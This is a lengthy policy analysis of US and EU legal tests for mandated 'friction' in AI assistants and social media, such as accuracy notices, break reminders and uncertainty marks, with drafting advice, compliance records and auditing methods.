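In 2012, an appeals court threw out the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) first set of graphic cigarette warnings, partly because it thought the images were meant to provoke emotion rather than inform. The agency's second set, issued in 2020, paired eleven statements about the harms of smoking with realistic pictures covering the top half of each pack's front and back. In March 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld them under Zauderer in *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA*. It held that a picture can be factual even if it upsets people.

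Two weeks earlier, the same court had refused to let Texas require health warnings on pornography sites. It agreed that the requirement regulated commercial speech, but did not accept that the warnings' claims about pornography's effects were uncontroversial. The strength of the scientific evidence seems to have mattered more than how alarming the warnings were.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the tobacco companies' appeal in November 2024. In January 2025, however, a district judge in Texas postponed the FDA's rule, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its powers by issuing eleven warnings when Congress had specified nine. A regulator can therefore win on free speech and still lose because it departed from its statute.

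### NetChoice v. Weiser

The case closest to a mandate for break reminders concerned a 2024 Colorado law covering social media platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state. Platforms had to give users under 18 information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health, supported by peer-reviewed research or a state resource bank. They could either design their own way of doing this, guided by standards the state had not yet published, or show a pop-up or full-screen notice. The notice had to appear once a minor had spent an hour on the platform within 24 hours, or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeat at least every 30 minutes. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation, and each consumer involved counted as a separate violation.

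NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Snap and YouTube, sued in August 2025. On November 6, a federal judge's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Martínez, 2025) blocked the law, eight weeks before it would have taken effect. The injunction is temporary, because the judge found that NetChoice was likely to win but did not issue a final ruling.

Colorado argued that Zauderer applied because the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, with users exchanging their attention and data for the service. Martínez replied that the court should look at the message the state requires, not at the platform's business. The health information was not an advertisement and did not refer to a particular product. Platforms also had no economic motive to provide it, since it would probably drive minors away. He regarded it as an opinion on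 a matter of social and scientific concern. He added that even if the court looked at the platforms' ordinary activity, choosing and arranging posts is expressive, like editing a newspaper. Letting platforms choose their own wording did not help Colorado's case, because they still had to convey the state's view.

Applying strict scrutiny, Martínez accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people about excessive use. But the state could have encouraged platforms to provide the information voluntarily or supplied it directly, as it was already doing through the resource bank. Colorado objected that lessons at school are no substitute for a notice at the moment of use. The objection is plausible, but Martínez noted that the state had offered no evidence for it. He also doubted that a small gain in effectiveness would be enough, which makes notices with small measured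 effects harder to defend.

Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit. Forty-three states and the District of Columbia supported the appeal in *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah, 42 Other States* (2026), from the Utah Attorney General's Office. They cited an analysis of 32 randomised studies in which restricting social media improved mental health. The brief dealt almost entirely with the state's compelling interest, which Martínez had already assumed in Colorado's favor. It did little to show that a pop-up was the least restrictive way to serve that interest. Because the studies tested the effects of restricting social media, they do not show that warnings lead people to use it less.

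The states also said a platform could comply just by telling minors how long they had been online, whereas Martínez read the law as requiring health information in the pop-up as well. A requirement to state only the time would have been much easier to defend.

MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026) reports that NetChoice responded in July 2026 that Colorado could deliver its own message, and compared the law to compulsory warnings on book jackets or before films. MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial". Colorado insisted in August that the information was factual and based on research. It dropped the appeal on December 2, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice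 from a legal group that had filed a brief against the law. The injunction stands, but judges elsewhere do not have to follow it, and the appeals court never ruled on its reasoning.

### The suits in Minnesota, California and New York

NetChoice is challenging three similar laws.

| State | When the warning appears | Who sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | After an hour's use or late at night, then every 30 minutes, if the platform chooses the pop-up | Minors | Blocked in November 2025; appeal dropped in December 2026 |
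| Minnesota | At every sign-in, until the user acknowledges it | Everyone | Took effect in July 2026, but the state agreed not to enforce it immediately |
| California (AB 56) | On first use each day, again after three hours, then hourly | Minors | Due to start in January 2027; suit reported in October 2026 |
| New York (S4505) | On first use of certain features, such as endless feeds, and periodically afterwards | Minors | Suit filed in November 2026 |

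No court had put Minnesota's law on hold when it took effect. The attorney general's office agreed to wait to enforce it while a judge considered the office's request to dismiss the suit, and said it would enforce the law if it won (MPR News, *Pop-up warnings on social media?*, 2026). In August the state was still urging the judge to reject the challenge (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026). The California and New York suits are newer. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported the California suit in late October, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced the New York suit on November 13.

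Minnesota has a better argument for the lighter test than Colorado did. Its *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) compares a sign-in to a purchase, because platforms earn advertising money from each visit. A warning at sign-in would resemble the gun-safety pamphlets that a Maryland county requires dealers to hand out with each sale. Another appeals court treated those pamphlets as commercial speech in 2024. The brief also cites a Colorado ruling, issued six weeks after Martínez's order, in which another judge of the same court treated labels for gas stoves as commercial speech.

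Minnesota's warning is cautiously worded too. It says "some studies" have linked too much social media use to symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and it identifies the state as the source of the message. A court could accept that the studies exist and still find the overall message controversial. In its complaint, NetChoice calls the subject a matter of "intense scholarly and social debate", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026).

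Some appeals courts have become more receptive to state laws on minors and social media. Martínez cited a district court's ruling against an Ohio law, but in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio. In their posts for the technology site Techdirt (*netchoice*), Masnick and Gellis attribute that decision to moral panic. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports a similar win for Georgia in October. Those laws restrict children's access and do not depend on a state-written warning, so the rulings offer only a little support for a friction mandate for adults.

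### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

AI firms would argue that their assistants' answers deserve at least as much protection as a social media feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to select and order other people's posts. An AI firm also makes choices about tone, values and forbidden subjects when it trains a model. But no employee chooses the words of a particular answer, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves decisions about content to an AI model is still expressing anything.

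Courts have not settled the matter. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In March 2026 a California court treated a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data as a regulation of commercial speech, according to Minnesota's brief, but that law covers firms' disclosures about their products, not the products' output. Another federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The judge emphasised the harm from spreading sexualised images, reasoning that has little bearing on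 an AI assistant's wrong answer about a contract.

Whether a model's answers are protected speech could decide a case about friction inside the answer, such as a required counter-argument. It hardly matters for a notice beside the chat window, because the notice is a message from the firm, which has free-speech rights either way.

### The five kinds of friction under these tests

**Standing notices** have the best chance of qualifying for Zauderer review. "May be inaccurate" is true of every current assistant, describes the firm's own product, and takes up little space. It also addresses a real problem, since Meta AI invented accusations against New York legislators. The weakness is that the notice could also appear on a short story, where it is irrelevant because nobody expects accuracy, and where it begins to resemble the compulsory warning on a book jacket. Hochul raised a similar concern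 in her veto. A rule that covered only services offering factual answers would be easier to defend. A notice that the user is talking to AI is equally factual, though a court might ask what it achieves if users already know.

The legal risk of **break reminders** depends on their wording. "You have been chatting for three hours" is a fact the software can measure. "Consider taking a break" is advice, and "long conversations harm your mental health" is the sort of claim that failed in Colorado. States could keep most of a reminder's function by requiring only the elapsed time, although users may find a bare number easier to ignore. The break suggestions in California, Hawaii and Oregon are more open to legal challenge than the reminders that a chatbot is not human.

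**Uncertainty displays** require the firm to assess its own answer. The Supreme Court has distinguished statements of fact, which express certainty, from statements of opinion, which do not, and a low-confidence mark looks like an opinion by that standard. Martínez relied on a Ninth Circuit decision against a California law that made firms assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the law forced firms to give subjective opinions. A firm could make the same argument against a duty to rate its answer on groin pain. It would be legally safer to require a statement about past performance, such as "In our tests, 83% of answers with this mark were right" (an invented figure), because that is a fact an auditor can check. Requiring firms to publish test results would be safer still, since courts have treated disclosures about training data and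 about platforms' moderation policies as commercial speech.

Verification steps and delays may carry no message. A screen that shows the recipient and total before an assistant makes a payment conveys only facts about that payment. A step that makes users declare something is legally riskier. NetChoice objects that Minnesota's law compels users to speak, because they must acknowledge the warning before continuing. A button marked "Continue" would avoid some of that objection, since pressing it does not express agreement with anything.

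Requiring **counter-arguments** is the hardest to defend, because the state would be ordering a firm to argue against its own answer. A court that regarded the answer as speech would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny. The firm could point to less restrictive measures, such as a health service's website, and to the risk of false balance. It would be better to require only the most important fact that would change medical or legal advice, but someone would still have to judge which fact that is. The state could not rely on a general exception for professional advice, because the Supreme Court refused to recognise one in NIFLA. Banning flattery raises the same problem because, as Martínez noted, the First Amendment treats compelled speech and compelled silence alike. New York's ban on certain chatbot statements to minors may therefore also face a challenge.

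### Friction as a limit on time, place and manner

In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch make the main legal argument for friction that carries no message. They compare it to rules that govern when, where and how people speak. A city may limit the volume of a concert or require a permit for a march, whatever the music or the cause. Such a rule must be neutral about content and narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and it must leave people other good ways to communicate. It does not have to be the least restrictive option. A short wait imposed on everybody before sending a message could meet those conditions.

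The Supreme Court gave this approach some support in 2025, when it let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. The checks burdened adults, who had a right to see the material, but the Court treated that burden as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. Its reasoning relied on states' power to keep such material from children, however, and nobody claims that a state may keep ordinary medical or legal information from adults.

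One objection is that a rule can seem neutral when it isn't. California barred social media platforms from sending minors notifications at certain hours, which seems to regulate only timing. A federal judge blocked that part of the law because apps such as ESPN could still send notifications at those hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification*. A friction rule that exempted search engines or news sites could fail for the same reason.

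The evidence favors friction on a few high-stakes questions and none on the rest, but a rule that covers medical questions and not recipes draws a line by subject, which usually triggers strict scrutiny. A delay on every answer is more neutral but slows millions of harmless exchanges, so a court might find that it burdens far more speech than necessary. It would also burden the people waiting to read the answers. A rule based on what the assistant does, rather than what it discusses, avoids much of this difficulty. For example, a requirement to confirm any payment or permanent deletion applies regardless of subject and mainly regulates conduct.

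Another objection is that the doctrine developed for streets and parks, which governments manage, while a chat window belongs to a company. This seems less serious, because courts have also applied intermediate scrutiny to neutral rules for private media, such as cable television. A greater obstacle is that a state would have to explain why it chose an honest delay, and experiments have not shown that one improves people's decisions.

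### Federal pressure on state laws

A state rule that satisfies the First Amendment may still conflict with federal policy. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, the Commerce Department to list them, and agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states that have them. It also called for proposals for a national law that would override them but leave room for state laws on child safety.

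An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, requires an act of Congress or a valid rule made under one. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, and in March the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework. States kept legislating, and most of the twelve companion chatbot laws came after the order. Many of their provisions protect children, which may make them less attractive targets than a mandate for general-purpose assistants.

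In a part particularly relevant to friction, the order told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful output. A state law that required an assistant to object to a correct answer would be an obvious candidate for override. A notice next to the answer does not change the output, and a well-calibrated confidence mark arguably makes it more truthful. The theory that the ban overrides such state laws would still have to hold up in court, since Congress wrote the ban long before chatbots existed and did not mention state AI laws.

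### The European Union

EU law protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but it has no equivalent of the American presumption against compelled messages. Courts ask whether a measure is proportionate: suited to a legitimate aim and no more restrictive than necessary. In 2016 the EU's highest court upheld a requirement for combined picture and text warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. A short accuracy notice on an AI assistant would probably pass this test easily, but a long delay on every answer might not, because a regulator would have to explain why a milder measure would not work.

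The larger limit is on who may make the rule. The AI Act harmonises the law across the EU, so a member state generally cannot add its own requirements for AI systems unless the Act allows them. The Act does allow other national transparency duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. A country could perhaps require a clinic to warn patients about its chatbot, but it would have more trouble ordering the chatbot's developer to redesign the product.

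Rules on online services restrict member states further. In a 2023 case brought by Google and other firms against Austria's media regulator, the same court held that a country may not impose general duties on a whole category of online services based elsewhere in the EU. Many large technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a French law requiring friction in all AI assistants could be unenforceable against the firms it mainly targets. Governments that want such a rule would do better to seek an amendment to the AI Act.

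## Writing the rule and documenting compliance

A friction rule that would survive in court can still fail if it is poorly drafted. New York's vetoed accuracy-notice bill, A3411B, imposed only one duty, but it did not specify which users it protected, how prominent the notice had to be, or how to count violations. The drafters of the next rule must decide which products and users it covers, what triggers the friction, whether to require a feature or a result, who is exempt, who is liable, how to count violations, and when to review the rule.

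### Products and users

The broadest option is to cover anything that generates content, as New York's bill did. This leaves few gaps but raises the problem of what accuracy means for a picture. Colorado's chatbot act covers services that are open to the public and mainly simulate conversation. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three advocacy groups, would cover any automated system that simulates conversation, whether or not the public can use it. A rule about wrong answers would be more precise if it covered services that compose their own answers to the public's factual questions. General-purpose assistants would still be covered when people use them to write fiction, so the trigger would have to exclude those conversations.

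New York's bill also left "user" undefined. Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025) pointed out that nobody could therefore assume the bill applied only to consumers. Limiting a rule to consumers would exclude most trained staff, who often have colleagues to check their work. Limiting it to minors might win more votes, but providers would have to find out who is a minor. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a provider could not treat someone as an adult based on an inconclusive age check. Some adults would therefore get the children's version or have to prove their age. A rule for all consumers would avoid this and also cover adults like Scott Winters, the pastor with the blood clot.

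### What triggers the feature

| Trigger | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | A notice beside each reply | Easy to inspect, and neutral about subject | People stop noticing it |
| A topic | Any question about symptoms | Adds friction where errors can do serious harm | Courts may apply strict scrutiny, and software must recognise the topic |
| A risk named in the rule | An answer that could lead someone to put off urgent care | Leaves routine medical questions alone | The provider has to judge the risk of each answer |
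| An action | A payment or permanent deletion | Easy to record, and mainly regulates conduct | Does not help when users act on bad advice themselves |

A topic trigger would have interrupted Scott Winters at his first question about dizziness and at every similar question for months. He might have stopped reading the warnings by the time he asked about the tenderness in his groin. A risk trigger could have first interrupted him at that question, but only if the software connected the tenderness with his weeks of lying still. A drafter can combine the two by naming a topic and requiring friction only when an answer within it is both unreliable and potentially harmful.

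### A feature, a result or a safe harbor

According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut bars firms from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This strict, results-based rule gives firms a strong reason to look for problems but does not tell them which safeguards would be enough. A rule that requires a specific feature tells firms exactly what to build, but the feature may not work.

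A safe harbor is a compromise in which the rule describes one feature that always counts as compliance but lets a firm use another if tests show that it works at least as well. Small firms get certainty, and larger ones can try something better. The feature in the rule should itself have passed a test, or the safe harbor will protect firms that copy a useless design.

### Exemptions

Tobey and colleagues report that every companion chatbot law except Hawaii's exempts business tools or chatbots with narrow functions. Colorado exempts some services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", which the Future of Privacy Forum asked the state in July to clarify (FPF 2026). The August draft clarifies that officials will consider whether the chatbot completes a bounded task, such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. A menu-based chatbot can also qualify if it cannot produce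 sexual content or hold a conversation about suicide.

That exemption suits a law about relationships with chatbots, but a drafter should not copy it into a rule about wrong answers. A symptom checker covers a single topic, yet it is one of the products where overreliance can do the most harm. It would make more sense for a friction rule to exempt services according to how much harm a wrong answer could do. A chatbot that only tracks parcels could be exempt, but one that recommends drug doses would not be, however narrow its subject.

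### Liability when one firm builds on another's model

New York's bill applied to owners, licensees and operators (Alston & Bird, 2026), but it did not rank or divide their duties. Suppose a clinic licenses a model from its developer and pays a software company to run the chatbot. If the chatbot stops showing the notice, the state could pursue any of the three, and each could blame the other two.

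Winters and colleagues would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. They define a provider to include anyone who creates, distributes or otherwise makes a chatbot available, so injured people would nearly always have someone to sue. However, a developer could end up paying because an app maker removed a warning without the developer's knowledge.

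The alternative is to assign each duty to the firm that controls the relevant part. The developer would supply a tested confidence signal and describe its limits, and the app maker would display the signal and test the finished product. Colorado's August draft rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing take a similar approach. A company that builds another firm's technology into its own product must obtain the developer's documentation and pass it on to its customers. A friction rule would also have to stop the app maker from switching the signal off.

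### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty depends much more on what counts as one violation than on the dollar amount per violation. In this hypothetical example, an assistant with 1 million users runs for 30 days without a required notice, and the maximum is $1,000 per violation. Each user uses it daily and receives 100 answers over that period.

| Unit | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
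|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | $1,000 |
| Product, per day | 30 | $30,000 |
| User | 1 million | $1 billion |
| User, per day | 30 million | $30 billion |
| Answer | 100 million | $100 billion |

A large firm would hardly notice a $1,000 penalty. The threat of a $1 billion penalty, even if no court is likely to impose it, gives the state considerable leverage in settlement talks and could keep small firms out of the market.

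Colorado chose to count violations by individual answer, the harshest unit in the table. It also raised the penalty from $1,000 per violation in an early version of its law, Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026), to a maximum of $5,000 in the final version.

For a missing notice, counting one violation per product per day makes more sense, because one design decision affects every user and the total grows until the firm fixes it. The daily penalty has to be large enough to matter and should depend on the number of users. At the €100,000 a day that France's regulator threatened in the cookie cases, 30 days of violations would cost a firm €3 million. For unauthorised payments or deletions, counting each action separately is better, because each one harms a particular person.

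### When to review the rule

New York's bill had no review date. A friction rule needs one because a useful warning can turn into a frequent false alarm as models improve. A fixed review, perhaps after two years, would require the regulator to compare the rule's effects with what lawmakers expected. A sunset clause, under which the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, puts more pressure on them to look at the evidence, but it also gives firms a reason to do the minimum and wait for the rule to expire.

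Lawmakers could instead write the aim into the statute and let the regulator update the details. Winters and colleagues, for example, leave the attorney general to set the metrics for monthly risk assessments and provide a template for notices. Updating the details this way is faster than passing a new law, but the statute has to give the regulator enough authority, or a court may block its rules, as happened with the FDA's cigarette warnings.

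### Testing the draft against the CCIA letter

Trade groups read bills for weaknesses, so their letters are useful even to drafters who disagree with them. When CCIA, which represents technology firms, asked Hochul to veto New York's bill in August 2026, it made several complaints about the wording, some of which no longer applied. It quoted a duty to "consistently apprise" users that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", which comes from an earlier print, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The mistake was easy to make, because the official summary on the New York State Senate's page for the final version still included "consistently apprise".

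| CCIA's objection | Does it apply to the final text? | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| "Conspicuously" has no definition | Yes, although the text now reads "clearly and conspicuously" | Specify size, position and how long the notice stays visible |
| "Consistently" and "inappropriate" have no definitions | No, the legislature removed both words | None needed |
| "Inaccurate" has no definition | Yes | Say what counts as an inaccurate answer, or limit the rule to factual questions |
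| Voice products cannot "display" a notice | Yes | Allow a spoken notice and say when it must play |
| An "instance" could be a session, a group of prompts or a single prompt | Yes | Name the unit |

The objection about the word "instance" is the most serious, because under the New York State Assembly's final text, each user who did not get the notice counted as a separate violation "for each instance". If an instance meant a day, the firm in the invented example would face up to $30 billion instead of $1 billion.

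The voice problem is easier to solve. CCIA feared that firms would have to play a warning before every response, but that fear rested on the word "consistently", which has been deleted. A general notice would need only one sentence at the start of the first conversation each day. A warning about a particular claim should play right after the claim, because a listener cannot go back and reread it.

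Defining "conspicuous" too exactly can create other problems. Colorado's August draft requires a permanent on-screen disclaimer to be at least as large as the largest other text on the interface, and Winters and colleagues' bill has almost the same requirement. If an app's name appears in 40-point letters, the disclaimer has to be at least that large and could fill much of a phone screen. A firm could get around this by shrinking the name. It would be simpler to require text at least as large as the assistant's answer, visible without scrolling.

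### Colorado's proposed rules

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's chatbot act on May 29, 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The act did not require the attorney general to write rules for chatbots, but his office thought rules would clarify firms' duties, especially what to include in an annual report (Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The office published a first draft on August 11 that covered both chatbots and automated decisions.

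The friction in this draft addresses whether users know they are talking to AI, not the accuracy of its answers. Adults must get a notice at their first interaction each day, whenever they ask whether the chatbot is human, and at least every three hours during a continuous interaction. A permanent notice can replace the three-hour one. An interaction can continue through pauses and across several threads, so starting a new chat does not necessarily restart the three-hour period. But the draft does not specify how long a pause must last to end the interaction, so two firms could time the same conversation differently.

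The rules for voice products used by minors are more flexible. The disclaimer has to be louder than the conversation and repeat at reasonable intervals. To judge whether the intervals are reasonable, officials would consider whether the firm tested users' understanding and made changes afterward, and whether the notices support safer decisions. These criteria bring the design standard closer to a performance standard without setting a pass mark.

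In the annual report, firms must state how often they referred users to crisis services, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that responded to a real risk of suicide or self-harm. A count of 10,000 referrals means little without the other two figures. A friction rule could similarly require the number of uncertainty warnings, the number of answers, and the share of warnings that appeared on wrong answers. Firms should also have to estimate how many wrong answers had no warning, since a firm could otherwise look accurate by warning very rarely.

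The August draft contains at least two mistakes. A trivial one is that its age groups run from 18 to "under twenty-five" and then "over twenty-five", which leaves out people who are exactly 25. The draft also requires the first annual report to cover all of 2027 but makes it due by July 1 of that year, so a firm can't comply with this requirement as written.

The office released a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The revised draft kept the start date of January 1, 2027, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In his cover letter, the attorney general said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind later decisions and asked for at least twelve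 months after the final rules appear. Other business groups wanted more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other advocacy groups called for stronger rules. The rules were still a draft at the hearing, and the details taken from the August version may change before the office adopts them.

### Three sample clauses

The following clauses are invented. All three aim to stop people from acting on wrong medical answers.

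The first is a design standard:

> When an AI assistant answers a question about a person's symptoms, the provider shall display beside the answer: "This answer may be wrong. A doctor or nurse can check it."

A firm could read "beside the answer" as allowing the sentence at the end of a long reply, where a phone user would have to scroll to find it. "A question about a person's symptoms" might cover a novelist's question about how a character with pneumonia would feel, but not a photograph of a rash uploaded with the word "normal?" The word "display" raises the same problem with voice products as in New York. A cautious firm could also comply by putting the sentence on every answer, but users would then be less likely to read it.

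The second is a performance standard:

> An AI assistant shall pass an annual test in which users accept no more than 20% of its wrong medical answers and at least 90% of its right ones.

"Users" could be doctors, who would spot more errors than the public. "Accept" could mean saying that an answer seems right or acting on it, and people often do one without the other. "Wrong" might not cover omissions. If an assistant lists five harmless causes of groin pain and leaves out a blood clot, each sentence may be true, so the firm could count the answer as right. The clause would then reward the firm for persuading people to accept that answer. The firm might also choose the questions, so the regulator would have to specify both the questions and the participants.

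The third is a duty to test and publish:

> At least once a year, and after each major update, a provider shall test whether users accept its AI assistant's wrong medical answers and shall publish the results.

A firm could describe every update as minor, test twelve of its own employees, or run ten trials and publish the best. It could also publish alarming results and change nothing, because the clause does not require it to act on them. A better version would define a major update as any change of model or change to how warnings appear. It would require firms to register each trial in advance, publish all the results and explain what they will do about poor ones.

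The third clause is the best starting point because the evidence for any particular display is still weak and the clause's flaws are easier to fix. But it would protect few people immediately, so a legislature that considers the danger urgent might add a simple safeguard, such as confirmation before payments.

### The compliance file

A regulator that visits once a year sees only that day's version of the product, so it needs records to find out what users saw at other times. California already requires documented risk assessments for companion chatbots available to children, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. A provider under a friction rule would need six kinds of record.

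| Record | What it contains | What an inspector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The harms considered, who might suffer them, and how likely and serious they are | Whether the firm recognised the danger before release |
| Design rationale | The feature chosen, the alternatives rejected, and the reasons | Whether it chose a weak feature because a better one would reduce use |
| Screenshots and recordings | Each notice on every type of device and in every language | Whether people could see or hear it |
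| User-test results | Methods, participants and all results, including failures | Whether the feature changed what people did |
| Change log | The date of each update, what changed, and the results of retesting | Whether an update weakened the feature |
| Complaints | What users reported, how long the firm took to respond, and what it did | Whether problems recur |

Screenshots are easy to collect, but a firm can need a lot of them. An assistant that runs on phones, tablets and computers in 12 languages needs 36 screenshots of each notice, plus 12 recordings if it also speaks. Software can produce these automatically after each update. The screenshots matter because a translation can be longer than the original and push a warning off a small screen. Colorado's August draft would require notices to be readable on every device people use and available in the languages the firm normally does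 business in.

The change log is probably the most useful record. In a hypothetical entry, a provider installs a new model on March 3. The provider retests and finds that the uncertainty mark appears on 35% of wrong medical answers, down from 50%, because the new model sounds more confident. The provider adjusts the threshold, and by March 9 the mark appears on 51% of them. The provider should also record in the entry how many right answers now carry the mark.

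Firms have a reason not to write such entries, since a lawyer could use them in court to show that the firm knew about a fault. A rule can offset this by rewarding honest records. Under Colorado's August draft, officials deciding whether a firm did what was technically feasible to protect minors would consider whether it had documented its tests, the failures it found and the alternatives it considered. The department could also ask for records or a demonstration to verify an annual report, and the firm would have 30 days to respond. The demonstration matters because even complete records can describe a feature that no longer works.

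Regulators should keep the paperwork manageable. Winters and colleagues would require risk assessments and public reports every month, which could absorb much of a small firm's time. An annual report, with retesting after major updates, would catch most of the same problems. Colorado's August draft also lets a firm submit a similar report it wrote for another state, with an appendix for anything missing.

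### One medical question in a compliant product

A hypothetical case shows how these parts would work together. Someone in Scott Winters's position uses a compliant assistant. The rule requires a warning when a medical claim is unreliable and a mistake could delay urgent care. The product and all the figures are invented.

A man types on his phone that his groin is tender and asks whether it could be dangerous. The software classifies this as a question about symptoms and checks the earlier conversation, where he mentioned spending weeks lying down because of dizzy spells. The model drafts a reply saying the pain is probably a strained muscle. A separate estimator gives that claim a 60% chance of being right, below the provider's 90% minimum for claims that could lead someone to put off urgent care.

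The assistant therefore changes the reply before showing it, so that it begins, "I'm not sure this is harmless. After weeks of lying down, pain here can be a sign of a blood clot, so ask a doctor to check it today." It then tells him to call emergency services if he has chest pain or trouble breathing. He can open the paragraph about clots on a health service's website with a single tap, which takes no more effort than copying the answer. The assistant does not make him wait or type his own diagnosis, because either would delay the advice to get help.

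The assistant would have spoken the warning before answering if he had asked by voice, and left it out if he had asked about a character in a novel. A new conversation in which he mentions only the tenderness is riskier, because the assistant would have no information about his weeks of lying down. It should therefore ask whether he has been less active than usual before it reassures him.

In the compliance file, the provider records the model version, confidence score, language, device type, and whether the warning appeared. It does not need to record the user's name or the text of their question. If the user later complains that the warning was missing, they can send the provider the conversation to check against the change log and screenshots for that version. If the warning failed to appear on their phone model, the provider can look for the same fault in other users' records and correct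 it. If the warning appeared and the user ignored it, the provider has complied, and the case should count as evidence on whether the warning works.

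## Testing a product and detecting evasion

The firm supplies the records in its compliance file, so a regulator also has to test the product. It can test at three levels: whether the required feature is there, whether it appears when it should, and whether it changes what users do. One person can check in an afternoon that a notice exists, but finding out whether it changes behavior can take an experiment with hundreds of people.

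| Level | Question | Who can run it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is the feature in the product? | Anyone, including journalists and consumer groups | An ordinary account on each type of device |
| Firing | Does it appear when it should, and only then? | Regulators, independent auditors and research groups | Many accounts, permission to run scripted conversations and, ideally, the firm's logs |
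| Behavior | Do users make better decisions with it? | Researchers whom the firm did not choose | A copy of the product without the feature, and enough participants |

Outsiders can test a lot with ordinary accounts, but only a regulator can compel a firm to cooperate. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sends notices that require online services to explain how they meet its expectations. California has been moving toward outside audits. A 2025 draft of SB 243 required regular third-party audits and a published summary, according to the California State Assembly. A California Legislature analysis describes a version of SB 1119 under which the attorney general would set standards for auditors' independence by January 2028 and give qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

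### Checking that the feature is there

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how one firm checked its chatbot against the disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Staff found three disclosures already in place: the feature's name, an AI icon, and an opening message that told users to verify results because AI can make mistakes. They spent about two hours on the review and the paperwork, and did not check whether anyone read the message.

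Repeated checks can reveal changes that a single check would miss. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a medical disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, such as chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. These figures count only disclaimers in the models' output, not a permanent notice under the text box.

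### Checking that it fires

To test whether a friction feature triggers correctly, an auditor needs some conversations that should trigger it and similar ones that should not. For a warning about urgent symptoms, the auditor could write "My groin is tender and I've been in bed for three weeks", then write a second message in which a character in a novel has the same complaint. The auditor would report how often the warning was missing when it was needed and how often it appeared when it wasn't.

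Auditors should run each pair of prompts on phones, tablets and computers, and in every language the firm supports. Some conversations should be long, because advice to see a professional can disappear over time, as Scott Winters alleges. A script could mention the bed rest in the fifth message and the tenderness in the sixtieth. With 40 pairs, three devices, five languages and three conversation lengths, the audit would need 3,600 conversations. Even if the warning appears in all of 300 conversations that should trigger it, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

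Software can run many of these conversations cheaply. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), simulated users with various vulnerabilities talked to nine chatbots for up to ten turns. The software connected directly to the models rather than through the consumer apps. This method can test what a model writes, but testing break reminders or on-screen notices requires using the app.

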